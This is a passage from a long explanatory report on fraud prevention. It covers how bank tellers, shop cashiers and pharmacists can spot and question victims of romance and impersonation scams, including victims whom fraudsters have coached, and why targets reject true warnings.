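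The split may arise because a message that banks never ask customers to move money to a "safe account" directly contradicts the impersonator's story, while a person in a false romance intends to pay the person named on the screen. In the romance case, checking that the name matches the account reveals no problem, and a general warning about fraudsters seems to the victim to be about somebody else. James Roberts, who runs the fraud team at an Australian bank, says in Commonwealth Bank's *Why human behaviour remains key to scam prevention* that "by the time you're making the payment, the deception has already been successful."

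Banks can easily count the customers who abandon a payment after a warning. NAB's *Scam warnings drive almost $50million in abandoned payments* (2025) reports that, over two months, the Australian bank's customers abandoned A$48.5 million of payments after seeing real-time alerts. Like other figures for money saved, this total doesn't show how much fraud the warnings prevented.

A randomised trial would give stronger evidence. Researchers at the Central Bank of Ireland and Trinity College Dublin registered one, *Experimental evidence on Educational Tips and Warnings within a Digital Payment App*, which they planned to finish in May 2025. It was designed to compare general tips, tips about a specific scam and a visual warning, all shown just before the customer confirms a payment. However, the app was a simulation, and participants in an online experiment have not spent months forming a romantic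 attachment to the payee. The Alipay experiment, which involved millions of real users, is closer to the evidence a bank needs.

Nobody appears to have published a controlled trial of conversations with a teller or a fraud specialist. *Modeling Behavioral Signals in Job Scams* (2026) lists randomised tests of cooling-off periods and context-sensitive warnings as future work. DeLiema and Kolluri wrote in *New Interventions for Older Adult Victim-Survivors of Financial Fraud* (December 2025) that there is "very little research on what works" to protect older adults. The case for a private conversation therefore rests mainly on individual successes like the one in Ohio and on the judgement of people who do the work. That may be enough to justify the conversation, which takes few resources, but it is a poor basis for estimating how often such conversations succeed.

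### False alarms, age and staff time

Because fraudulent payments are rare, even accurate software will mostly stop honest customers. To illustrate with invented rates, if one payment in 10,000 is fraudulent, and the software catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging one genuine payment in 1,000, about 11 out of every 12 flagged payments are genuine. A bank that sent every flagged customer to a branch would soon anger customers and exhaust its staff.

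The usual approach is to reserve the more intrusive steps for the riskiest payments. *Using behavioural economics to understand and prevent APP fraud*, from the British payments regulator (PSR), suggests reserving warnings for these payments too. Customers stop noticing messages that appear all the time, an effect that Grant Thornton's *Mitigating APP fraud through behavioural economics* calls "alert fatigue". In a survey reported in Finextra's *Banks scam warnings failing to stop their customers taking risks*, only a third of British adults said they read their bank's fraud warnings before paying. Frontier Economics found that the extra delays since 2023 fell mainly on riskier payments and customers, and saw no clear sign that people were using Faster Payments less.

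Some of those customers are old and may reasonably resent questions about their own money. BankSafe was designed for older customers, and the average victim in the pilot was a woman in her seventies. Its supporters can reply that older people have less time to recover from a large loss and want the help. In an AARP survey (2024), 92% of adults over 50 wanted their bank to train employees to recognise and stop exploitation.

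That is a good reason to train staff but a weak reason to treat age as a warning sign. Social Justice Ireland's *Mapping Financial Fraud* summarises Irish research in which risky online behaviour predicted fraud better than demographic characteristics did. The Central Bank of Ireland's *New Central Bank research reveals one in three Irish adults have experienced fraud* lists sending money to people met online but never in person as one such behaviour. The research covers fraud of all kinds, so the pattern may differ for romance scams. Still, a teller who asks the same questions of every customer making an unusual withdrawal will miss fewer younger victims and insult fewer older customers. Pitts reacted to a change in her customer's usual behaviour, which would have been just as odd in a 35-year-old.

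Phelan, O'Donnell and McCarthy (2019), in *Safeguarding Older People from Financial Abuse*, surveyed 898 employees of five Irish banks and found that 66.5% had at some point suspected that a customer was being financially abused. Cases raised in interviews included undue influence, scams and customers who might not have been capable of making the decision. A teller with a queue can't resolve such cases alone, which is an argument for specialist teams and for managers who, like Pitts, can leave the counter for 20 minutes.

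Frontier Economics estimated that such teams, together with claims handling and paperwork, cost British firms an extra £44 million to £56 million a year, compared with a £73 million fall in annual fraud. Some firms also said that the work had drawn staff away from preventing other kinds of fraud.

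## Questioning a customer who has been told what to say

Bank staff can question a customer at length and learn nothing if a fraudster has coached the customer's answers. Coaching works against tellers and phone specialists as well as warning screens.

### How coaching works

The High Court's *Philipp v Barclays Bank UK PLC* (2021) describes about four weeks of coaching in unusual detail. In late February 2018, a man calling himself Jonathan Watts told Robin Philipp, a retired doctor, that he worked for the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the British financial regulator. Watts said he was investigating staff at Dr Philipp's bank, HSBC, and at the firm that managed Dr Philipp's investments. By mid-March, Dr Philipp and his wife Fiona had sent £700,000 to the United Arab Emirates, supposedly for safekeeping.

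Watts gave Dr Philipp an ordinary explanation to offer for each step. On Watts's instructions, Dr Philipp told HSBC's fraud team that the couple wanted to divide their money for personal reasons, and told his financial adviser that they had to move quickly to buy a bigger house. At a Barclays branch, he volunteered that he had dealt with the receiving company before. Watts also told the couple that the HSBC employee who had first phoned about suspicious activity was one of the suspects, which gave them a reason to distrust anyone who might interfere.

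Minutes before a police officer arrived at the couple's home, Watts phoned to say that the local police might contact them. He then listened to the visit through Dr Philipp's mobile phone, and he listened the same way in the Barclays branches. Barclays later said that one employee would have left Mrs Philipp alone in a private office for a while, with time to think, but by the couple's account Watts was still on the line.

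*Would I lie to you?* (2026), from the Australian bank ANZ, reports that some customers come into its branches wearing headphones or with a phone in a pocket and receive instructions while they talk to staff. A guest article for the security company Tripwire describes a woman whose supposed investigators had her keep her phone on inside the bank, probably so that they could learn what staff ask. Staff should find out early whether anyone else is listening, and ask the customer to end the call. In IBTimes UK's *81-Year-Old Outsmarts 'Chase Bank' Scammers After Being Told To Withdraw $9,000*, the customer mentioned the caller only after an employee had checked the receiving account and found something wrong. The employee told her to hang up, and the transfer never took place.

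Customers give some false answers without being told to. "Mrs D", in the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5861491*, misled several firms, partly because she had been coached and partly of her own accord. "Mr R", in the Ombudsman's *DRN-5921156*, believed he would lose his money if he told the bank the truth. He also argued that he had been right to say his later payments were not investments, because they were for fees. A customer who reasons this way can mislead a bank without feeling that he has lied.

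A coached answer often sounds fine on its own, and the contradictions appear only when somebody compares several answers. In the New Zealand Banking Ombudsman Scheme's *Bank missed signs of scam* (2025), a customer called "Jayne" told her bank on three separate occasions that a payment was for her partner, then her business partner, then her cousin. She also gave recipient details that did not match her earlier ones. Her bank did not warn her about a scam for months.

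### Why a correct prediction builds trust

Researchers for the British consumer group Which? interviewed 20 victims of APP fraud in 2022 for *The Psychology of Scams*. A man posing as an employee of her bank told Aliyah, aged 19, that a warning would appear and that he would remove it before her next payment. The warning disappeared because she was paying the same person again, but she concluded that the man controlled her account. Another victim, Ruth, said the caller described each screen before she saw it.

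A correct prediction should raise someone's trust only if an honest person would be more likely to make it than a fraudster would be. Anyone who has used the same bank's app can predict its screens, so the caller's accuracy was almost no evidence of who he was. But Ruth didn't know how easy the prediction was, and it seemed to her like inside knowledge.

A fraudster who predicts the bank's warning also weakens it, just as Avery weakened the warnings of Mandy's friends by calling them jealous in advance. The fraudster in the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5809541* told "Mr P" that banks can't be trusted and always say they have encountered a scam. The claim is persuasive partly because banks do stop many genuine payments.

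Staff can try to counter the fraudster's coaching by telling the customer what a fraudster would have said about the bank. In the Ombudsman's *DRN-4433579*, Santander told "Mr T" that scammers instruct customers to lie to their bank, but he still said he was moving money into savings and that nobody else was involved. In the Ombudsman's *DRN-6332340*, Santander questioned a couple twice and warned them about the specific fraud they were caught up in, but they kept to their story. Both complaints concern frauds that succeeded, so they can't show how many other customers the same warnings stopped.

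### Sixty frauds that got past the bank

The FCA's *Combating romance fraud* (October 2025) examines how firms deal with customers who have been told what to say. It covers 60 confirmed cases at six banks and payment firms, with losses from £100 to £428,249. In 42% of the cases, or about 25, the victim gave the firm a misleading explanation. Some claimed to have met the fraudster or known them for a long time, and one produced fabricated documents.

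The other 58% did not necessarily tell the truth, because firms may not have questioned some of them. The review does not report how many victims firms questioned. If they had questioned 40 of the 60, for example, 25 of those 40, or 63%, would have misled them.

At least one victim was open with staff about what was going on. This customer told them about a plan to send cryptocurrency to Iraq because a "partner" in the military accepted nothing else, and staff had screenshots of the conversations. Nobody recognised the fraud during four separate interventions. In this case, the firm needed employees who knew what a romance fraud looks like, not better ways of detecting lies.

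Another victim made 15 international payments through a branch, totalling £190,000, and said the money was for property in their country of origin. Staff did not ask for documents or question why the money was going to several accounts in different names. At a third firm, which relied heavily on fixed chat scripts, the FCA found missed opportunities and poor outcomes in nearly every case it reviewed. Fixed scripts also make it easy for fraudsters to coach victims, because one victim's conversation shows them what the next victim will be asked.

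The better interventions took longer and were more specific. One employee sent a victim case histories of romance fraud and suggested comparing them with the victim's own situation. By the time the employee rang back, the victim had become suspicious, and the firm prevented further losses. Other staff sat down with victims to check the fraudster's claims, for example by searching for other uses of a photograph. One firm called a victim 11 times over six weeks, though some calls may have been aftercare.

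The review can't show how often these approaches succeed, because the FCA looked only at cases in which the fraudster had obtained money, which left out customers who changed their minds before the first payment. It also has no count of how often firms tried each approach, so the contrast between good and bad practice is based on examples and the regulator's judgement.

### One payment, four ways of checking it

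Suppose a woman of 58 asks her branch to send £12,000 to a new payee and says it is for a loft conversion. She has been writing for four months to a man who says he is an engineer on an oil rig, and he has told her what to say. The next customer makes the same request and really is having her loft converted. An employee takes each woman into a private room and makes sure that nobody is listening on her phone.

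The employee could start with a standard warning and ask whether anyone has told the customer to make the payment or to lie about it. Both women say no, so the employee learns very little from the answer. "Mr B", in the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-6241069*, also said no when asked directly about lying, although the fraudsters had coached him. Barclays' script for large payments in 2018 advised customers who were not completely certain to stop and talk to someone impartial, but Mrs Philipp was certain. The warning is still worth giving because it takes less than a minute, hardly bothers an honest customer and may reach a target who has not been coached.

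The employee can learn more by asking open questions, such as who is doing the work, how the customer found them, what she has paid so far, and what happens after this payment. A customer who is really paying a builder can probably describe his visit and any problems with the scaffolding. A customer who has been coached may have prepared only a purpose for the payment. *Detecting false intentions using unanticipated questions* describes earlier experiments in which liars and truth-tellers gave similar answers to expected questions about their plans, but liars gave less detail or otherwise differed when the questions were unexpected.

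An employee may not notice the difference during the conversation, however. In *Unanticipated questions can yield unanticipated outcomes in investigative interviews*, Parkhouse and Ormerod (2018) had 60 students carry out an errand on a university campus and another 60 pretend they had. Ten trained interviewers then questioned them. Unexpected questions did not raise the interviewers' accuracy above chance, but other people who read the transcripts were better at judging who was lying when the transcripts contained such questions. Lying about an errand for a few pounds is very different from lying to protect a supposed fiancé, but the result is still a good reason to write the answers down and let a colleague read them.

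The most useful check is to compare the customer's story with what the bank already knows. If the first customer has never paid an architect or a deposit, and a loan reached her account last week, her story is doubtful however calmly she tells it. Mrs Philipp's lawyers said Barclays should have asked similar questions, such as why so much money had suddenly appeared in her account and why her husband had not sent it abroad himself. Barclays disputed their account of what staff had asked. The UK Supreme Court later held in *Philipp v Barclays Bank UK PLC* (2023) that the bank had no duty to refuse a payment she had authorised.

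A manipulator can prepare a customer for open questions by coaching her to tell a fuller story or one that contains true details, so a detailed answer doesn't prove much. Hesitation doesn't prove much either, because in *Detecting lies in investigative interviews through the analysis of response latencies*, honest participants also found unexpected questions considerably harder than expected ones. A customer who really is paying for work on her loft may not remember the builder's surname, and may resent having to explain what she does with her own money. It helps to tell her first why the bank is asking, and that she can look things up.

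Next, the employee could ask for evidence, such as a written quotation. The first customer may have nothing to show, which would justify a pause, or she may have a forgery. The second may need to go home for the paperwork, and some small builders never write any. In *Ombudsman Decision*, from the Channel Islands Financial Ombudsman (CIFO), "Ms T" told her bank that she had a tenancy agreement and a copy of the landlord's passport. She was telling the truth, but the landlord was fake and she lost her £1,075 deposit. The ombudsman was satisfied with the bank's questions. But the documents had come from the person she was about to pay, so they were no more reliable than that person.

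The customer's messages would probably reveal much more than a quotation, but asking to see them is also much more intrusive. It makes sense to ask only when her other answers conflict, and to let her choose what to show.

A check through an independent channel avoids much of this difficulty. The employee looks up the building firm's number and asks the customer to ring it. In Bank Australia's *How a bank consultant stopped a travel scam*, an employee would not process a payment until the customer had confirmed the account details with the travel agent by phone. A scammer had broken into the agent's email and changed the invoice. That customer had not been coached, but the same call would expose an invented loft conversion if the builder had never heard of the woman. An honest customer would face a short delay, but she may find the call less insulting than more questions because it tests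 the builder's details rather than her honesty.

The phone number used to check a caller's identity has to come from somewhere other than the fraudster. Dr Philipp looked up the National Crime Agency's number on its website, as Watts suggested, and was reassured when an incoming call appeared to come from it, but incoming calls can display a false number. After a close friend told him he was being scammed, he rang the real FCA, but was reluctant to give the exact email address Watts was using because he feared wrecking an investigation. The next day, on Watts's advice, he told the regulator to close the case.

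With some payments, the employee has nobody to ring. Mr P, Mr B and Mrs D all sent money to accounts in their own names before it went on to the fraudsters, so checking the payee's name would have found nothing wrong. The employee then has to ask where the money will go next and check that instead, for example by looking up the investment firm with the regulator. If the customer says the money will stay in the new account, the employee has little to check.

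### Would better questions have stopped them?

Ombudsmen often have to decide how a customer would have answered questions the bank never asked. In Mr P's case, the ombudsman agreed that Santander should have asked probing questions about £20,000 of payments but thought the questions would have failed. Mr P had been in contact with the fraudster for about two months and called her his wife and soulmate. Even after he believed all his money was gone, he wrote that he wanted to "find a way forward together".

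Mr B's representative argued that open questions would have worked on him, especially at an earlier payment of £19,950, before he had invested so much. The ombudsman was not persuaded, partly because Mr B had already told a lender that a loan was for home improvements. However, CIFO's *CS25 Case Study Investment Scams* concludes that a phone call to a couple making unusually large payments would probably have stopped the fraud. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-4230576*, the ombudsman also thought questions would have uncovered several warning signs, including a plan to invest in "virtual property".

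Earlier lies are good evidence that a customer would have lied again, but weaker evidence that the bank would still have believed the lie after a second and third question. Mr B told Santander that he was moving £4,000 because he was about to travel, and the bank reasonably accepted this. His representative pointed out that the same explanation would have sounded odd for £19,950, but nobody tested that explanation.

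Some customers need far more than one conversation. ANZ's head of customer protection says in The Nightly's *Big banks are now providing emotional support to their customers* that staff sometimes spend hours with one person. Santander's *Don't let scammers break your heart and your bank* (2024) describes a specialist team that resolves some cases within a day and spends months on others. Santander estimates that the team saved £13.7 million between 2021 and 2023.

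A customer who remains unconvinced can also send money another way. Jayne's bank eventually told her it believed she was being scammed, refused her payments and cancelled her access to international transfers. In early 2022 she began sending money through a remittance agency instead, and lost another $15,000.

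## Stepping in at shops, money-transfer counters and pharmacies

When Jayne's bank refused her payments, she found a remittance agency that would take them. Fraudsters often steer people away from banks and towards gift-card racks, money-transfer agents, cryptocurrency kiosks and parcel counters.

### Why fraudsters choose these counters

*Love as Bait*, a review of research on online romance scams, lists money-transfer companies, gift cards and cryptocurrency among the ways victims pay. Gift cards suit fraudsters because the victim only has to read out the numbers on the back, and an accomplice anywhere can spend the balance within minutes. A transfer agent can pay out cash in another country, a kiosk converts cash into cryptocurrency that no bank can recall, and a parcel of cash leaves no payment record. Americans sent scammers $212 million through gift cards in 2024, according to FTC data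 in AARP's *Scams and Fraud*.

A shop doesn't have the payment history that makes a bank suspicious, and a customer refused at one shop can try another. In AARP's podcast episode *Why Gift Cards Are Gold Mines for Scammers, Part 2*, Amy Nofziger, who runs AARP's support for victims, describes a woman who bought $10,000 of Google Play cards at six home-improvement stores. The woman recognised the scam before she sent the numbers, but was left with the cards because shops don't take them back.

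In a minute or two, a cashier may see a customer stay on the phone, pick several gift cards of one brand, ask for high values and pay in fresh banknotes. At a transfer counter, the sender may never have met the recipient. A parcel clerk may hear a vague description of the envelope's contents. Cryptocurrency kiosks are often unattended, so a built-in limit matters more there. California has capped kiosk transactions at $1,000 per customer per day since January 2024.

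The victim of a long-running romance scam may show none of these signs. If she calmly buys $100 of gift cards every Friday, the only clue is the repetition, and a cashier who doesn't regularly work Fridays will miss it.

### Two minutes at the till

Store managers told Marti DeLiema, who studies elder fraud at the University of Minnesota, that a cashier can't open with questions about scams. They suggested asking how the customer's day is going, then remarking on the number of gift cards and asking who they are for. A cashier who is still worried can ask whether the customer has met that person and whether somebody told them to pay this way.

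If the answers are troubling, the cashier should leave the cards unactivated, explain why and call a manager, preferably away from the queue. Staff should call the police if someone has threatened the customer or is waiting outside. If the customer insists, the manager should decide whether to refuse the sale. If the sale goes ahead, staff should advise the customer to keep the receipt and speak to someone they trust before giving anyone the card numbers.

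Scammers can defeat the questions by coaching their victims. Nofziger has spoken to victims whose scammers told them to say the cards were a wedding present, because otherwise they would have to pay a tax. DeLiema, Volker and Worley (2023), in *Consumer experiences with gift card payment scams*, interviewed 27 people who had experienced these scams and found that direct questions prevented fewer losses than outright refusals to sell. The finding relies on a few people's memories, and a refused customer can go to another shop. But a mistaken refusal does less harm at a till than at a bank. A shopper wrongly refused $500 of gift cards can choose another present, while a customer whose bank wrongly stops a payment may lose a house.

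### What happened when researchers tried to buy

For *Protecting Retail Customers from Gift Card Payment Scams* (Bailey and DeLiema, 2022), researchers posing as shoppers tried to buy $400 to $1,000 of gift cards at 23 stores in a large American city. They rolled dice to choose the brand of card and the checkout, so that they couldn't pick a cashier who looked easy to fool. A second researcher queued behind the shopper and listened. Shoppers who reached the point of paying said they had left their wallet at home.

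Nearly 80% of the stores displayed warnings about gift-card fraud, but the stores' measures would have limited only about five of the 23 purchases (22%) and stopped about two (9%). Some cashiers helped the shopper get around a limit by offering to split the purchase into two transactions, which the shopper could do alone at a self-checkout.

One cashier did much better. She told a graduate student that a friend had fallen for a similar scam, and she was worried enough to call security after the student left to get her wallet.

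The shoppers were nervous on their first visits but soon relaxed, so most cashiers saw less distress than a terrified victim of a fake tax call would show. This makes the test a little unfair to the stores, but a calm shopper is probably a good stand-in for someone buying cards for a supposed fiancé. The test can't measure how many real victims turned back because of a sign, since the shoppers were going to the till regardless.

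### "One in four" were warned

AARP often cites a finding that a shop employee warned one in four people who were buying gift cards in a scam. It comes from AARP's *Gift Card Scams* (2022), a survey of 2,179 American adults. The follow-up questions cover 458 people who had been asked to pay by gift card, 111 of whom bought the cards. About 28 of those 111 said they had received a warning.

All 28 had therefore bought the cards anyway. AARP does not report how many of the other 347 were warned and put the cards back, so the survey doesn't show how often warnings work. It does suggest that most buyers heard nothing from staff. They loaded about $200 on average, which is an ordinary amount to spend on presents.

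When AARP launched a free 15-minute course for shop staff, with Walgreens and Best Buy as the first retailers, it projected that such training could save consumers tens of millions of dollars a year. The projection relies partly on DeLiema's 2019 survey, which had no fair comparison group, so the projection is weak evidence of what the course achieves.

The course could still be worth 15 minutes. In an online survey of about 300 cashiers, two-thirds said they had received some kind of training. But many of the cashiers and managers DeLiema's team interviewed had learned only to spot stolen credit cards, which protects the shop rather than the customer.

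### Japan's convenience stores

Japanese police publish counts of scams that shop and bank staff stopped. The figures below come from the Tokyo Metropolitan Police Department's *令和８年上半期における特殊詐欺の認知・検挙状況等について* (2026), a provisional report on the first half of 2026. The averages are calculated from its totals.

| Who stepped in | Scams stopped | Money protected | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bank staff | 353 | ¥1,140 million | ¥3.2 million |
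| Convenience-store staff | 343 | ¥33 million | ¥97,000 |
| Friends, acquaintances and bystanders | 104 | ¥82 million | ¥790,000 |
| Delivery workers | 2 | None recorded | None recorded |
| Everyone, including groups not listed | 898 | ¥1,287 million | ¥1.4 million |

Tokyo police recorded another 3,138 scams in the same months, nearly all of them completed. The people in the table therefore stopped 898 of 4,036 known attempts, or 22%, down from 28% a year earlier. Convenience-store staff alone stopped 8.5%. In 2026 the people in the table saved under 4% of the money at stake, partly because 70% of the money victims lost went through online banking or cryptocurrency.

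The figures most relevant to long-running manipulation come from rural Shimane Prefecture, whose *令和６年中のＳＮＳ型投資・ロマンス詐欺発生状況について* covers only investment and romance frauds that began on social media. In 2024 the authorities recorded 61 of these frauds and 18 more that someone stopped by speaking up. The 18 interventions were 22.8% of the combined total, a rate close to Tokyo's, but they protected ¥11.75 million, while the 61 victims lost about ¥580 million.

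The average stopped payment was therefore about ¥650,000, and the average loss was ¥9.5 million. Staff may have caught some frauds early, before the sums grew. They may also have stopped one payment in a long series, so the two counts can overlap, as with the Banking Protocol. The rate leaves out unreported frauds. The rate is better evidence that shop workers can notice these frauds than that they save a fifth of the people involved.

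Convenience stores in Japan often have cash machines and sell prepaid cards, so their staff see people making transfers. The police also give them practical help. Saitama Prefectural Police's *特殊詐欺の現状と対策* describes boards that staff can use when they approach likely victims of a tax-refund scam. A board helps a shy employee start the conversation and shows the customer that the warning comes from the police.

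### When the agent profits

Western Union and MoneyGram rely on shops and other agents that earn commission on transfers, and some of those agents took part in the fraud. In 2009 the FTC alleged that 131 of MoneyGram's more than 1,200 agents accounted for over 95% of the fraud complaints it received in 2008 about transfers to Canada. MoneyGram paid $18 million and agreed to tighten its controls. In 2018 it agreed to pay $125 million to settle allegations that it had broken that agreement and a later one with prosecutors.

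In January 2017, Western Union admitted aiding and abetting wire fraud and agreed to pay $586 million in a settlement with the FTC and the US Justice Department. In 2004, its security staff had proposed suspending any agent that drew 15 fraud complaints within 120 days. The company didn't adopt the rule, which the Justice Department said would have led to action against more than 2,000 agents by 2012.

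These cases are a reason to check complaint records before blaming clerks. If about a tenth of agents account for nearly all the complaints, removing them will probably do more than putting a poster on every counter. An honest clerk who sends a payment also can't tell whether the agent paying it out works with the fraudster. Closing one route has limits, since Nofziger noticed gift cards replacing wire transfers after authorities cracked down on transfer companies.

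### What the law asks of American shops

Over five years, six US states passed rules for sellers of prepaid cards, according to a National Conference of State Legislatures count reported in PaymentsJournal's *More States Are Tightening Their Gift Card Regulations*. Most require a notice about fraud, which in New York must be at or near the card display or the till. Only Maryland and New Jersey went further, with rules on matters such as packaging and staff training.

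The law firm Reed Smith explains that Maryland's training rule covers employees who regularly sell "open-loop" cards, which work at many businesses. The rule took effect in June 2025. Greenberg Traurig's *S3587 New Jersey Regulates Sale and Display of Physical Gift Cards* (2025) describes a New Jersey law that applies to all physical gift cards. Shops must instruct the employees who sell them and display a notice in the state's exact wording. The law took effect in October 2025, but the state delayed enforcement until February 2026.

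The New Jersey notice tells shoppers that no legitimate business or government agency will ever ask for payment in gift cards, according to WRNJ Radio's *New Jersey now requires stores to post gift card scam warnings*. Like banks' warnings about "safe accounts", the notice is more likely to expose someone impersonating a business or agency than someone posing as a fiancé. A warning about people the customer has never met would be more useful against romance fraud.

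### What is fair to ask of a cashier

The managers DeLiema interviewed wanted to protect customers but also had to keep the queue moving. One said that staff earned $15 an hour and were not going to be detectives. Others worried about combative customers or losing their jobs, and some had given up on people who would not believe them. A retailer may also earn money from each card, which gives it little reason to slow the sale.

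Training does not remove any of these pressures. DeLiema argues that head offices should tell cashiers plainly that they may refuse a sale they believe is part of a scam, as they already can with alcohol and tobacco. A written policy would also let a cashier point to the rule instead of arguing about the customer's boyfriend. If the customer becomes aggressive, the cashier should step back and leave the matter to a manager or security.

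Nofziger suggests that card companies use software to slow a transaction when someone spends a gift card far from where it was bought, a minute after the purchase. Shop staff wouldn't have to confront the customer, though the software would sometimes delay a genuine last-minute present. The delay would also give a frightened customer time to think, but it would probably do less for someone caught in a long romance scam.

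### Three jobs for a pharmacy

Many American pharmacies sell gift cards, so their cashiers face the same problems as cashiers in other shops. Walgreens says its staff have an advantage because older customers return regularly for prescriptions. That is plausible for a pharmacist who has known a patient for years, but less so for a cashier at the front till.

A pharmacist may also notice signs that someone else is controlling a patient. A companion might answer every question, refuse to leave the patient alone, or collect all the patient's medicines and withhold them. These signs can have innocent explanations, since carers often speak for patients and collect their prescriptions. The pharmacist can ask to speak with the patient alone for a few minutes, as for any private consultation, but should not confront the companion, because coercive control can involve violence.

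The third job is to offer a safe place to ask for help. Under the British government's Ask for ANI scheme, which began in January 2021, a victim of domestic abuse could say "ANI" ("Action Needed Immediately") at a pharmacy counter. PSNC's *Community Pharmacy involvement in Ask for ANI scheme hailed as a success* explains that staff would take the person to the consultation room, where they could get help reaching the police or a support service.

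The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Thousands of pharmacies participate in domestic abuse codeword scheme* reported that 4,224 pharmacies had joined within months of the launch, and after a year the scheme covered more than half of all UK pharmacies. Recorded use was low. According to the journal's *More than 180 people referred to domestic abuse support*, a minister said the scheme had helped 186 people in all, including 38 in 2022 and 50 in 2023. If about 4,200 pharmacies were still taking part in 2023, there was one recorded case that year for every 84 of them. The true number of cases is probably higher because pharmacies did not have to report them.

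The government ended the scheme in pharmacies in November 2024, saying it had been a pandemic measure. According to UK Parliament, the independent evaluation that ministers commissioned covered a pilot in job centres, so it can't show what happened to people who asked for help in a pharmacy. Many pharmacies also offered their consultation rooms under Safe Spaces, a separate charity programme that would continue, according to Community Pharmacy England's *PQS* (2024).

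None of these figures concerns scams, and a code word is unlikely to help most scam victims. To use one, a victim has to know that something is wrong and want a stranger's help. A man buying gift cards for a woman he hopes to marry thinks he is just running an errand. A private room could still help him if a pharmacist who knows him takes him there to ask what the cards are for.

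## Warning someone who does not want to hear it

A pharmacist who has taken a customer into a private room, or a sister who has got her brother alone, still has to find words the person will listen to. Convincing people that they are scam victims is among the biggest challenges for police in Singapore, according to The Star's *Tough love to protect scam victims*. Psychologists have several explanations for why people reject true warnings, and these suggest different remedies. *The Scammers' Psychological Warfare*, a review article, describes psychological research on how scams work and how to prevent them as "just emerging", so many of the explanations rest on experiments about other subjects.

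### Why people reject true warnings

Someone who accepts that her fiancé is a fraudster loses the relationship she thought she had. In *Emotional Attachments in Abusive Relationships* (1993), Dutton and Painter studied 75 women who had recently left abusive partners. Women whose partners had alternated between cruelty and kindness tended to feel more attached to them six months later. Romance fraudsters also mix affection with reproach, as Donnie did with Jean Booth. An attached target may accept the facts and still stay in touch, like Mr P, who wanted a way forward with his "wife" even after he believed his money was gone. Company would probably help him more than further proof.

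Money already spent can also keep people paying. For *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (1985), Arkes and Blumer arranged discounts for randomly chosen buyers of theatre season tickets. Those who paid full price went to more plays in the first half of the season, although everyone held the same tickets. A target who reasons this way talks mostly about getting the money back and becomes harder to persuade as the losses grow. Continuing to pay isn't always a fallacy, because a £5,000 "tax" is worth paying if you believe it will release £200,000.

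In *Mass Marketing Elder Fraud Intervention*, Langton, Preble and colleagues (2023) analysed payments by about 1.4 million victims, using records that American postal inspectors seized from four mail-fraud operations. The results fit the idea only loosely. In the sweepstakes scams, the average payment rose only from $24 the first time to $25 after the twentieth. Across all four operations, the average gap between payments shrank from 201 days to 20, but scammers sell lists of people who pay, so frequent payers also receive more letters.

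Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance (1957) holds that people feel discomfort when two of their beliefs clash, such as "I am careful with money" and "I gave £20,000 to a fraudster". They ease it by changing whichever belief is easiest to change, which often means deciding that the warning is wrong. Festinger and Carlsmith (1959) paid students to tell someone that a dull task was interesting. Students who got $1 later rated the task more highly than those who got $20, apparently because $1 was too little to justify the lie.

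Recent research has been less favorable to dissonance theory. In 2024, 39 laboratories repeated a related experiment in which people wrote an essay against their own opinion. Those who felt free to refuse changed their opinion no more than those who had no choice. Festinger's best-known field study, *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), described a small group that began seeking converts after a predicted flood failed to arrive. Thomas Kelly's archival research (2025) indicates that the group had already sought converts before then and that members soon gave up their beliefs. Dissonance should make a target more certain after a warning, so it isn't needed to explain why a target remains only as certain as before.

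The psychologist Jack Brehm (1966) used the term "reactance" for resistance to pressure. People who feel that someone is taking a choice away want it more. Pennebaker and Sanders (1976) put up signs in university toilets and found more graffiti where the signs sternly forbade it than where they politely asked people not to write on the walls. This pattern may not hold for love. A 1972 study of couples linked interference by parents to deeper love, but Sinclair, Hood and Wright (2014) linked disapproval from family and friends to less love. A target who is reacting to pressure says "it's my money" and hardly discusses the facts. Giving her a real choice should calm her.

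A target who accepts a relative's warning also has to admit the mistake to that relative. When Langton and colleagues surveyed mail-fraud victims, 94 of the 134 who answered the question had not talked to anyone about the fraud, though some may have thought that $25 wasn't worth mentioning. An ashamed target may agree with everything and then hide the next payment, or confide in a stranger but not in her family. Shame can also be dangerous. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) records that agents who contacted victims of cryptocurrency fraud referred 38 of them for suicide intervention in one year. Whoever breaks the news should stay for a while or make sure someone else does.

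Early payouts give the target a reason to trust the scheme. Ward (2025) explains in *FBI tries new tack to thwart crypto crimes* that victims see large profits in a dummy account, and the scammers sometimes let them make a small withdrawal. A person who gets money back feels she has tested the investment, and will probably show the result to anyone who doubts her. She is most likely to reconsider when a larger withdrawal fails, which is when the retired sportswriter called his nephew.

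Sometimes the manipulator has already given the target an answer to critics. In the early 1960s, the psychologist William McGuire found that people who had read weak attacks on a belief, along with replies to them, better resisted a later, stronger attack. Avery did much the same when he told Mandy in advance that her friends were jealous. A target prepared this way gives different critics the same answer, often in the manipulator's words.

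### The warning as one more piece of evidence

The simplest explanation for why targets reject warnings is that they have months of apparently good evidence and the critic offers one claim against it. They don't need any special bias to side with the evidence they have. Which? found that fraud victims had often questioned the scammer or tried to check the story, so many victims were weighing evidence that happened to be bad.

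Suppose a woman first thinks a new suitor is as likely to be genuine as fake, so the odds that he is genuine are 1 to 1. Over four months she notices five reassuring things: he writes every day, his voice suits his photographs, he remembers her mother's operation, he sends flowers, and he repays a loan of £200. She thinks each is twice as likely from a genuine man as from a fraudster. If she follows Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a belief, she doubles the odds five times, to 32 to 1, and is 97% sure he is genuine.

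A police officer then warns her. She thinks an officer would give this warning in 80% of cases where the man was fake and, by mistake, in 10% of cases where he was genuine. The warning is eight times as likely if he is fake, so she divides her odds that he is genuine by eight, which leaves 4 to 1. Although she took the officer seriously, she is still 80% sure that the man is genuine.

Her sister's warning may count for less. If the woman thinks her sister would object to 80% of fake suitors and 80% of genuine ones, the warning gives her no evidence either way, and she stays 97% sure. The warning can even make her more confident if the suitor has told her that her sister is jealous and attacks only real happiness. If she now expects an objection in 80% of genuine cases and 40% of fake ones, the warning doubles her odds that he is genuine to 64 to 1, or more than 98%. Dr Philipp's fraudster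 set up the same effect when he accused the bank's staff.

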